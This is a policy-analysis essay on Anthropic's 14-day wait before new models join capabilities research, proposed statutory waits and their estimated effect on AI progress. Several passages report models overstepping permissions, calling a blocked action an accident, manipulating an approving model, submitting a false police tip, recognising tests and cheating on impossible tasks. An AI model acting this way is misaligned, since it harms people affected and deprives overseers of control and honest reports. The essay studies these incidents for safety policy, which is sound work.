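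Researchers can study a model by watching its ordinary internal use, so allowing that use during the wait is less of a loophole than it seems. A complete ban on internal use, like the one Wang proposed, would keep a flawed model away from the company's systems but leave researchers with only artificial tests to learn from. Anthropic's version gives them two weeks of real work to watch before the model is used to develop its successor, so the value of the wait depends heavily on how closely they watch.

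### Misbehaviour that surfaced late

The one-day review of Mythos Preview missed the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Anthropic admitted this behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use after the review. The company had been concerned about long jobs on networked computers, which were hard to test under pressure in advance.

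Most of what emerged was recklessness. The forum post *claude mythos preview system card* reproduces a passage of the system card in which Anthropic describes rare incidents where the model took excessive measures to finish a difficult task. Earlier versions also seemed, in rare cases, to hide what they had done. Once, a model whose instructions allowed it only to read information tried to post a comment on GitHub, a site for sharing code, because it could not get what it needed any other way. After the system blocked the command, the model called the attempt an accident. In another incident, an earlier version was doing a programming task that a second model had to approve. After several rejections, the earlier version inserted text designed to manipulate the second model into accepting the work.

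It is hard to tell whether 14 days would have been enough to see all this. *Overview*, another page of the same guide, says Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, so the incidents in it were found within six weeks of the first internal use. Some may have appeared in the first two weeks. IST reports that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that Anthropic considers the final model greatly improved. A wait that begins when training ends would therefore have started after most of these incidents had happened.

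The attack on Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents, one of the events that led Amodei to support a slowdown, raises the same difficulty. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right about the timing. A wait after training, however long, comes too late to catch an incident that happens before training ends.

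In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the incident went unnoticed for much longer than two weeks. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a series of unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

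Haiku 4.5 sent the tip within moments, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The 14-day rule would not have applied to this model, which had been on public sale since October 2025 and was far from the frontier. But if staff overlooked a similar action by a new frontier model on its third day, the wait would end before anyone had read the evidence. A longer wait would help only if someone used the extra days to look for such actions.

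That may get harder as models improve. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can productively give a more capable model more autonomy, which gives them an incentive to oversee it less closely. Such a model also tends to do tasks in less intuitive ways, so a casual glance reveals less. Anthropic's staff did come to give Mythos Preview more freedom than earlier models, with less frequent human involvement.

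### Rare problems and slow problems

Whether two weeks is enough depends on why a problem is hard to find. It may be rare, or it may take a long time to develop.

Testers need many trials to find a rare problem. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time it does a task. The chance that testers see no misbehaviour in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) for small *p*. For that chance to be 5%, *pn* must be about 3, so testers need roughly 3/*p* trials. Mythos Preview got around network restrictions during training at a rate of 0.01%, so testers would need about 30,000 trials to catch behaviour that rare. Anthropic's monitoring found some misbehaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs in internal use. At that rate, testers would need at least 1.5 million trials.

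If a behaviour occurs 0.01% of the time, an audit of 2,300 sessions has only about a one-in-five chance of catching it. The real chance is better, because the audit's scenarios are designed to provoke bad behaviour. Still, a model can pass an audit and then surprise its users, because together they run far more tasks.

Automation is a good answer to this problem. A company with enough chips can run a million short trials in much less than two weeks. Anthropic also found Mythos Preview far more effective than older models as an investigator, both at provoking worrying behaviour and at making scenarios realistic. Since the rule exempts safety work, the company could assign a new model to this job from the first day. A model might be lenient when auditing itself, so Anthropic ran the audit twice, once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles, and found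 no sign of favouritism. The two runs produced different individual findings but the same overall comparison between models.

Two weeks of testing can miss problems that develop slowly. If a job takes a model four days, testers can fit three such jobs, one after another, into 14 days. Running a thousand copies at once gives them thousands of four-day jobs but no evidence of what happens in the fifth week. Wang therefore expects groups of agents, very long tasks and memory carried between tasks to need longer waits. A model that keeps notes may work well until its accumulated notes misstate its instructions. Groups of agents also take a lot of computing to study, because a thousand agents working together for a week produce only one observation of group behavior.

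Testers can fit some long tasks into a short period because a model works faster than a person. A job that would take an engineer a month may take the model a day or two. Testers can also skip the early part of a session, as Anthropic sometimes did by starting an audit from a real earlier session in which a model had behaved badly and letting the new model continue. The company acknowledges that this method can make a new model look better than it should, because the tests revisit situations where older models went wrong and could miss equally bad behavior elsewhere.

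A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research counts this among the main weaknesses of testing a finished model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise warns that developers may increasingly have to consider abilities that make assessments unreliable. Running the same tests for longer would not help. Anthropic keeps many of its scenarios secret to keep them out of training data, where later models could learn to recognise them. It has also tested its methods on models that researchers deliberately made misaligned, though it acknowledges doing less of this than it intended.

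Two weeks is much better than one day for finding rare faults in short tasks, and it gives people time to investigate what the automated tests find. It is a weak safeguard against faults that appear only after weeks of continuous work. These faults are likely to become a bigger share of the danger because models are doing increasingly long jobs.

### A wait that ends on a date

Amodei named no test that a model must pass during the 14 days and no consequence if researchers find a problem, so Anthropic could follow the rule as announced without studying the model at all. He could have required, for instance, a completed alignment audit or a written decision by the responsible scaling officer.

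Other safeguards at Anthropic do depend on results. The first version of Mythos Preview went into use only after passing the one-day review. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay to the company's next pretraining run if safety work falls short. That delay combines a minimum period with a condition, and Anthropic could do the same with the 14-day wait.

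The table compares the possibilities in three invented cases. Each entry is the first day the new model could take part in capabilities research.

| What happens | 14 days only | Passing tests only | 14 days and passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests finish on day 5 and find nothing | Day 15 | Day 6 | Day 15 |
| The tests reveal sabotage on day 12, and the fix takes until day 40 | Day 15, unless Anthropic chooses to hold the model back | Day 41 | Day 41 |
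| The model passes on day 5, office use exposes a fault on day 10, and the fix takes until day 20 | Day 15, unless Anthropic chooses to hold the model back | Day 6, before anyone knows of the fault | Day 21 |

In the third case, combining the two rules works better than using either alone, because the fixed period allows time for the fault to appear and the condition requires the company to act on it.

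Requiring a model to pass tests before it can be used has a serious drawback, however. If passing lets a team start using its best research tool, everyone waiting for that tool has a reason to prefer an easy test and a charitable reading of the results. Under a fixed wait, the results don't affect when the team can start, so safety researchers can look for problems without colleagues pressing them to hurry. This is an advantage of Anthropic's design, but only as long as bad results have no consequences.

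The disagreement is also part of the wider debate about slowing AI. elifland and romeo were partly responding to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who favours blocking internal use of new models and mostly discusses basing this on risk assessments. Lifland opposes, at least for now, making progress depend on whether safety has kept up with capability. He prefers limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, and he also supports waiting periods.

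Under any rule, someone has to decide what a worrying result means. The Frontier Model Forum recommends making clear who is accountable for decisions based on assessments, so that companies act on what they find. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer already approves internal uses of its models and could take on this decision too. Anthropic has not said whether anyone must review the findings before the fifteenth day.

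## How much a wait of 14, 60 or 90 days would slow AI progress

Amodei's other reason for the wait is to slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. A 14-day wait delays Anthropic's progress by less than 14 days, because capabilities research continues with the previous model. The company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it.

### The cost of a single wait

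Let s_old be the speed of capabilities research with the previous model and s_new the speed with the new one. In a wait of W days, researchers do W × s_old of work when they could have done W × s_new. The shortfall is W × (s_new − s_old). After the wait they work at speed s_new, so the time they need to make up the shortfall is

W × (1 − s_old/s_new) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
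|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old speed | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 times the old speed | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Even if nobody could do any useful research with the old model, one wait would cost W days and no more.

Cotra thinks AI has made training methods at Anthropic improve two to three times as fast as they used to. If that gain came in four equal steps, one for each of four new models, each model would have raised the speed of research by 19% to 32%. That would make the first row the better guide to a single generation today, though later models could bring bigger jumps.

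The true steps may be smaller, because extra chips for experiments also speed up research. An AI company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more of these chips, and a wait doesn't take the chips away. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once the extra chips are counted, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, against METR's tentative 80%. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training models, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for testing ideas.

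Tadepalli uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in training methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A new model that doubles the available labour would therefore make research only 46% faster (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), because twice the labour has to share the same chips. Waiting 14 days to use such a model would delay research by a little over four days. To double the speed of research, the new model would have to multiply the available labour by about 3.5.

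The table also overstates the slowdown, for two reasons. First, an experiment that needs ten days on the chips takes ten days whichever model set it up, but the simple formula assumes that a better assistant speeds up all research equally. Second, researchers can save the jobs that suit the new model and start them all on the fifteenth day, which recovers some of the lost time.

### When new models arrive before the wait is over

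So far, each wait has ended before the next model appeared. If new models start to appear before the wait ends, researchers will always be working with one that is several versions old.

Suppose the wait is 60 days, a company finishes a new model every 20 days, and each model makes research 10% faster than the last. Researchers are always three models behind. Since 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is about 1.33, they work at about 75% of the speed the newest model would allow, and lose 15 days out of every 60. Adding up the time lost to three separate waits gives 16 days, which is slightly too high because overlapping waits partly hold back the same work.

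If a new model came every five days, a 60-day wait would leave researchers twelve models behind, working at less than a third of the speed possible without the wait. A wait of fixed length therefore slows research more when models are improving quickly. In practice the effect would be weaker, because slower research would also delay the next models, so they would no longer arrive every five days.

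The 14-day wait has much less effect than the longer waits at either rate. With a new model every 20 days, the wait ends before the next model arrives, and the company loses about 6% of its research time. With a new model every five days, researchers are two or three models behind, and the company loses roughly a fifth of its research time.

### Gould and Bostock's estimate

The total delay is the sum of the waits over the takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. Gould and Bostock calculated it on 2 December, two days after Amodei's announcement, using the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

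The AI Futures Project's model simulates the feedback loop between AI systems and AI research. It tracks "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the training methods.

The simulation starts from a forecast of when AI will be able to take over programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this milestone as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than do without it. The group first used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete to estimate the effective compute the milestone would require, but it was never clear what task length corresponded to the milestone, or whether any finite length did.

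Lifland and colleagues now prefer to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long the percentage gain in speed takes to double, then extrapolate. For example, if AI makes engineers 50% faster (an uplift of 1.5), one doubling would make them 100% faster than they are without AI (an uplift of 2).

Gould and Bostock say the delay is small because researchers keep using a model during the wait that is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra "year or two" he hoped for in September.

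The day before, Lifland published estimates for two earlier milestones, based on the same group's modelling. Lifland assumed that the waits would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | Lifland |
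| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer. They agree well with Gould and Bostock's, but all the figures come from versions of one model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

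### Why the delay is longer than the wait but still short

The delay exceeds the wait because the company has to wait many times on the way to superintelligence. The simple formula shows roughly how the costs add up. If a new model makes research faster by a small fraction, the wait for that model costs about the same fraction of W. A 5% improvement costs about 5% of the wait. Adding up all these small costs gives

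total delay ≈ W × ln R,

where R is the factor by which better models speed up research between the start of the rule and the milestone, and ln is the natural logarithm. By this approximation, the total hardly depends on whether the speed-up comes in a few big steps or many small ones, as long as every step triggers a wait.

| Total speed-up from better models (R) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
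|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 days | 42 days | 62 days |
| 10 times | 32 days | 138 days | 207 days |
| 100 times | 64 days | 276 days | 414 days |

The delay stays modest because it grows with the logarithm of the speed-up, so going from a tenfold speed-up to a hundredfold one only doubles it. Even if AI eventually makes research a hundred times faster, a 14-day wait delays progress by about two months. Gould and Bostock's 37-day delay corresponds to a speed-up of about 14 times.

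The approximation overstates the delay from long waits. In Gould and Bostock's results, too, a 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day one but produces only 3.4 times the delay. Each extra step behind the newest model adds less delay than the one before. A company whose model allows half the possible speed loses half of each day's progress, and if its speed halves again, it loses three quarters rather than all of it.

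Delaying AI progress by a year or more would therefore require a much longer wait, closer to the nine months that *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested in August.

METR's latest measurements of models' time horizons give a sense of how far behind "slightly behind" is. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

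If models improve smoothly at that rate, researchers who must wait will have the following model when the newest one reaches 27 hours.

| Wait | Growth in time horizon during the wait | Time horizon of the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | About 25 hours |
| 60 days | 46% | About 18 hours |
| 90 days | 77% | About 15 hours |

For most purposes, a model that can manage a 25-hour task is nearly as useful as one that can manage a 27-hour task. A drop to 15 hours is more noticeable, but the researchers would still have a far better model than any available a year earlier. These percentages can't be used directly in the formula, because a model with a 46% longer time horizon does not necessarily make research 46% faster. Capabilities also jump when a new model arrives, so the gap on a given day could be much larger or smaller than the table shows.

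### What could change the estimate

Tadepalli's argument about chips affects the total delay as well as the delay from a single wait. Suppose research becomes 14 times faster by the time superintelligence arrives, but better models account for a factor of only 3.7, and more compute for the rest. The total delay from 14-day waits then falls from 37 days to about 18. If METR's larger estimate of AI's contribution is right and continues to hold, the total falls by less.

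The rule's coverage matters just as much. If half of the gain in research speed (measured by its logarithm) comes from small updates between generations, and Anthropic exempts those updates, the total delay is about half as long. A late start also shortens the total delay, because a wait cannot delay speed-ups that have already happened. If the first 14-day wait comes well into 2027, the rule will miss some of the takeoff that Lifland's January start includes.

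It is also uncertain how quickly AI's research judgement will improve. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI quickly gets better at what researchers call taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) thinks this is too simple. A company can check fairly quickly whether an improvement found in a small experiment carries over to a large training run, so AI can learn to predict that. It is harder to check whether higher test scores mean that a model is more useful, so AI has less clear feedback to learn from and may improve more slowly at judging this.

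ronbodkin built a variant of the model with help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In the variant, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI's judgement about real usefulness improves by 0.5 standard deviations and its judgement about scaling up improves by 3 standard deviations. AI able to outperform top experts at nearly all white-collar work then arrives in February 2029. If both kinds of judgement improve by 3 standard deviations, it arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

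That one assumption moves the date by 20 months, far more than a 60-day wait does in Gould and Bostock's estimate. It need not change the length of the delay much, because that depends mainly on how much faster research becomes, not on how long the acceleration takes. But it changes how valuable the delay looks. A further three and a half months is a big extension if the takeoff is due to finish in seven or eight months, but matters less if it will take more than two years.

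Cotra's simple extrapolation from METR's results points to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. On that timetable, the 14-day wait would add about a tenth to the time remaining and the 60-day wait about a third. Both are much less than Amodei's extra year or two. Lifland still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible", which seems fair for a rule that lets research continue during the wait.

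A wait also delays superintelligence only if it applies to the company that would otherwise build it first. If Anthropic waits and a rival overtakes it, the date depends on the rival's progress.

### Häggström's 84 days

Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally, supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer prevent it from becoming more capable and taking control. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

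Häggström's calculation deliberately favours Anthropic by assuming that no progress happens during the waits (s_old = 0 in the formula) and that no unused advances build up to be exploited afterwards. If the old model keeps doing research during the waits, six waits delay progress by about 19 days if each generation makes research 30% faster, and by 42 days if each one doubles its speed. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days falls within that range, though they measure the delay to a different milestone and do not assume six generations.

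The 84 days is therefore best read as the maximum delay from six waits. Häggström says that six generations may be a gross overestimate, which would lower the maximum. More than six waits would raise it, but if they came from small updates, each would add only a few hours or days. His main point holds either way, because even on assumptions that favor the rule, it gains less than three months.

### Comparison with limits on computing power

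A limit on computing power slows all capabilities research, whereas a wait withholds only the newest model's advantage. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than a fixed share of their compute for capabilities research and development, leaving the rest for other work, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, their name for the runaway phase of AI progress, by a year. That is almost three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait and ten times the delay for a 14-day one.

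Larsen and Dean give an example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. If a cap cut that share to 15% and the amount of research labour stayed the same, progress in training methods would fall to about half its former speed under Greenblatt's equation, because (15/64)^0.45 is about 0.52.

The real slowdown could be greater, because AI labour also needs chips. Larsen and Dean count the compute that runs AI agents for capabilities research towards the cap, so the company would have to run fewer agents or fewer experiments. If labour fell as much as compute, research would run at less than a quarter of its former speed. But a company under a cap would drop its least useful experiments first, which would offset some of the slowdown.

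The one-year figure is uncertain. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal. They also think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up a more durable policy.

elifland and romeo compared caps with waiting rules a week before Amodei's announcement. They rate caps as similarly good or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect. A wait does little at first and more later, when models improve faster and the newest one has a bigger lead over the one in use. If politics were no obstacle, elifland and romeo would have both.

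Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run also holds back one part of development while the rest continues. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the results when the run starts. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would have a larger effect because it would repeatedly slow the research itself.

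### The tightest loop

In the passage that Reece quotes, Amodei acknowledges that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 days or more he wants in law, but argues that it is enough to stop a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one. He does not claim that it will cause much delay in total. A rule could prevent immediate use and still have little effect on the date of superintelligence, so his argument should be assessed separately from the total delay.

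If Anthropic keeps the rule, and the rule covers unfinished checkpoints as well as finished models, no new model can do capabilities research until it is at least 14 days old. At present, though, Anthropic could do only part of what the rule prevents. Pretraining alone takes weeks or months, so a model cannot produce an entirely new successor within days of being finished. It could help with shorter jobs, such as writing better exercises for reinforcement learning, and an improved version might follow fairly soon, but people still direct the research.

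The wait matters more as development speeds up. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic produces far fewer than 26 generations a year, so the 14-day wait has little effect now. A 60-day or 90-day wait could slow a company that improves its best model every month or two.

A hypothetical case shows what the wait would do if the loop became extremely fast. Suppose that when today's model does the research, a company's newest model becomes a better researcher at a rate of 5% a day. This rate is proportional to the ability of the model doing the research, so a model twice as good would raise it to 10% a day. Assume also that the company can use each day's improved version as soon as the rules allow, and that shortages of chips or ideas never slow progress.

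| Rule | Time until the newest model is 50 times as good a researcher as today's |
|---|---|
| No wait | 20 days |
| 14-day wait | 42 days |
| 60-day wait | 73 days |
| 90-day wait | 78 days |

Without a wait, the newest model is about three times as good as today's after two weeks, and 50 times as good less than a week later. With a 14-day wait, it is twice as good after two weeks, five and a half times as good after four, and 50 times as good just before the end of the sixth week. The wait gives the company about twice as long to see what is happening and intervene. That supports Amodei's claim, but progress still accelerates, and six weeks is not long to find and fix a serious fault.

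Gould and Bostock quote Amodei describing the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods slow a nuclear reactor's chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, and operators can stop the reaction by inserting the rods fully. A waiting period can lengthen each cycle of the AI loop but can't stop it, because the older models keep working.

The invented case also shows that lengthening the wait eventually stops adding delay. Going from 60 to 90 days delays the fiftyfold improvement by only five more days, because today's model, working at 5% a day, reaches it on day 78 without help from its successors. Under a wait of any length, research can still go as fast as the models already in use allow. A cap on compute can slow it further, because it also limits how many copies of those models a company can run and how many of their ideas it can test.

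## The 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei wants in law

Anthropic can change or drop its 14-day wait whenever it likes, but Amodei wants Congress to make a longer wait compulsory. In the passage of his November essay that Lifland reproduces, he suggests a "waiting period" of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a "qualified agency" could extend substantially. During that period, no company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable.

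The statutory waiting period avoids a problem of definition. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt full RSI, but a law against full RSI would have to specify how much human involvement is enough. If it required a person to approve each step, a company could comply by having an engineer click through hundreds of approvals an hour. For the first two or three months, a waiting period would bar the new model from any research that makes future models more capable, so regulators would not have to judge how closely people supervise such research.

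Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which Gould and Bostock quote, fits the proposed law better than Anthropic's own rule. Under the law, an agency could lengthen the wait when AI research speeds up, much as a reactor's operators push the rods further in when the reaction speeds up. Operators can also pull the rods back out, but Amodei mentions only lengthening the wait, so it is unclear whether the agency could shorten it.

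The agency might also be slow. US agencies usually change a rule by publishing a draft, taking comments and then issuing a final version, which often takes more than a year. Superintelligence could arrive sooner than that, according to Cotra's simple extrapolation. Congress could let the agency act by quick order, but that would leave more room for the "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" that Amodei wants to avoid when the government blocks a model.

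Safety and security teams could use the new model from the first day, as they can under Anthropic's rule. But capabilities teams would have a stronger incentive to pass off their projects as safety research, because doing so would gain them up to three months instead of two weeks.

### The rest of the outline

The speed limit is the fourth of five principles in Amodei's outline. Parekh says the principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The first would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The third would put embedded evaluators inside every frontier company,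 much as bank supervisors keep examiners on site. The fifth would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, which states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have obeyed the rules.

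The power to block a model would fill a gap in the 14-day rule, which expires regardless of what researchers have found. If researchers discovered sabotage on day 55 of a 60-day wait and needed another month to fix it, the government could, under the outline, keep the model out of use until they finished. Parekh thinks this power, combined with the fifth principle, comes close to a licence to train, and calls it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Lifland accepts the disputes such decisions will cause, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities.

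A federal minimum works well for the length of a wait, because if federal law required 60 days and California required 120, a company could obey both by waiting 120. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law should replace state rules because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. That objection is stronger against differing definitions than against differing waits. If two states disagreed about which work counts as safety research, a company would have to sort every project twice.

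### The two waits compared

| | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Statutory waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Company rule, adopted as an experiment | Outline for legislation |
| Length | 14 days | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Trigger | A model that advances the frontier of capabilities (whose frontier: unspecified) | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities (how much greater, and than which model: unspecified) |
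| Start | After training (which checkpoint: unspecified) | Unspecified |
| Barred use | Research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models |
| Exemptions | Safety and security work | Safety and security work (legal definitions: unspecified) |
| Who can change the length | Anthropic | A qualified agency could lengthen it (power to shorten it: unspecified) |
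| Who is bound | Anthropic | Companies at or near the frontier (cut-off: unspecified) |
| Who enforces it | Anthropic | Unspecified, presumably the same agency |
| Penalty | None announced | Unspecified |

The two rules bar similar uses, but their differences could matter in court. Anthropic's rule covers all future models, whereas the legal version mentions only future frontier models. Read literally, the legal version would let a company use its new model to train a small, cheap one, provided the small one stayed below the frontier. If the small model were good at running experiments, researchers could use it to help develop the next frontier model while the model that trained it was still in the waiting period.

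The legal wording is broader in another respect. Anthropic's rule depends on the purpose of the work, but Amodei's outline bars using a model to "enhance" future ones. That could cover any use that improves later models, even the chip code and data filtering that he calls mundane. Congress would probably have to list the permitted tasks or let the agency do so.

The outline is also unclear about whose use of the model it would restrict. If the ban applied only to the developer, rivals could still use a newly released model for AI research. If it applied to everyone, the developer would have to monitor its customers for signs of AI research, which would be impossible once it had published the model's weights.

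The penalty matters because a company could gain a lot by breaking the rule. In June, Anthropic proposed civil penalties for false statements, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such a penalty would apply to a company that lied about when it finished training, but not to one that openly used its new model on day 20 and treated any fine for doing so as a business expense. The law would therefore need a separate and much larger penalty for breaking the wait.

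### What the extra weeks would add

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027 and produces a new generation every six months.

| | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wait ends on | 15 March | 30 April | 30 May |
| Working days in the wait | 10 | 44 | 64 |
| Share of the six months | 8% | 33% | 49% |
| Four-day tasks that testers can run one after another | 3 | 15 | 22 |

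The longer waits would be a clear improvement for safety research. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks, which is longer than a 14-day wait but less than half of a 60-day one. Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview's misbehaviour six weeks after first using the model internally, so a 60-day wait starting at that first use would have covered the whole period. Testers would also have time to build an experiment for a behaviour they had not expected, which Apollo Research could not do in the 12 days before Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

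Capabilities researchers would go without the newest model for a third to a half of each generation, though Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months. The extra time for study is therefore at least as good a reason for the law as the delay, but only if companies use that time. Amodei's requirement for a risk assessment would help, because each company would have to produce a document that regulators could read and question.

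### Why Anthropic's own wait is shorter

Amodei calls the 14-day rule a "first small step" in the passage Häggström quotes, which suggests that the company is trying out the procedure. During a two-week wait, it can learn how to classify tasks, control access and handle disputes without first committing to three months.

Reuters attributes the gap to outside pressure. AI companies have to balance safety against investors' demand for new models, which are crucial to staying competitive. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. Parekh reports Amodei's observation that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone would run a real risk of falling behind.

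The two explanations are compatible. A law would make American rivals wait as well, so Anthropic could accept 60 or 90 days without falling behind them. But if competition keeps the voluntary wait short, successful trials won't lengthen it by much. Anthropic would probably stay near 14 days until its rivals adopted similar rules or Congress required a longer wait.

### A nine-month wait

Lifland and colleagues had suggested a far longer wait in August. Under one of their four options, companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least a set number of months earlier, "perhaps 9". The model from the calendar above would become available for AI research on 1 December. METR finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so nine months is two and a half doublings. When a company's newest model could handle 27-hour tasks, its researchers would be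 using one that could handle tasks of about five hours.

Besides the delay itself, Lifland and colleagues want to postpone the moment when the models doing AI research can sabotage it or make the next model loyal to themselves instead of to people. A model that has been in ordinary use for nine months is less capable than the newest one, and its developer has had far longer to learn how it misbehaves. A 60-day wait offers a weaker form of the same protection.

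The simplest of their other options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models. A milder option would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research done in the open, leaving 5% for everything else. The most ambitious would have independent assessors enforce a limit on risk, for example less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues would start with the simple measures and work towards the harder ones, but would choose between the compute shares and the nine-month rule instead of imposing both.

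Lifland and colleagues concede that a model's age is an imperfect proxy for the danger it poses. Careful and careless companies would wait the same nine months, so neither would gain anything by making its model safer. They consider a limit on risk ideal because it would reward the careful company, but they think it needs more preparation and would be easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

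A longer wait is harder to enforce. Auditors have to recognise when someone is using a model for AI research, and the same coding assistant might fix both the billing system and a training program. After nine months, the permitted model would be so far behind that engineers would notice the difference in every task and be strongly tempted to use the better one.

A nine-month rule could also force abrupt changes when it began and ended. If it covered existing models, researchers would have to return to much older tools the day it took effect. If Congress later repealed it, they would move overnight to a model with more than five times the time horizon, whereas repealing a 60-day rule would increase the time horizon by less than 50%. A long wait can also leave a worse-behaved model running experiments. Mythos Preview, for example, cheated less often than its predecessors on Anthropic's tests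 of impossible tasks.

These considerations favour starting with a shorter wait and lengthening it in steps, which Amodei's outline allows, but they don't rule out a wait longer than 90 days.

### Whether a national law can buy enough time

Lifland is "excited" about waiting periods and would make this one longer, but he thinks a slowdown by the United States alone couldn't last long enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up their work. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

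He would begin with a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to get an international slowdown. He would have development resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Development would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States took steps to slow China down.

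Amodei rejects the first step. In his November essay, he gives three reasons against stopping or pausing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also favours coordination with China, the third step of his September plan, and welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Lifland complains that the new essay gives coordination so little space, as if a domestic slowdown might be enough.

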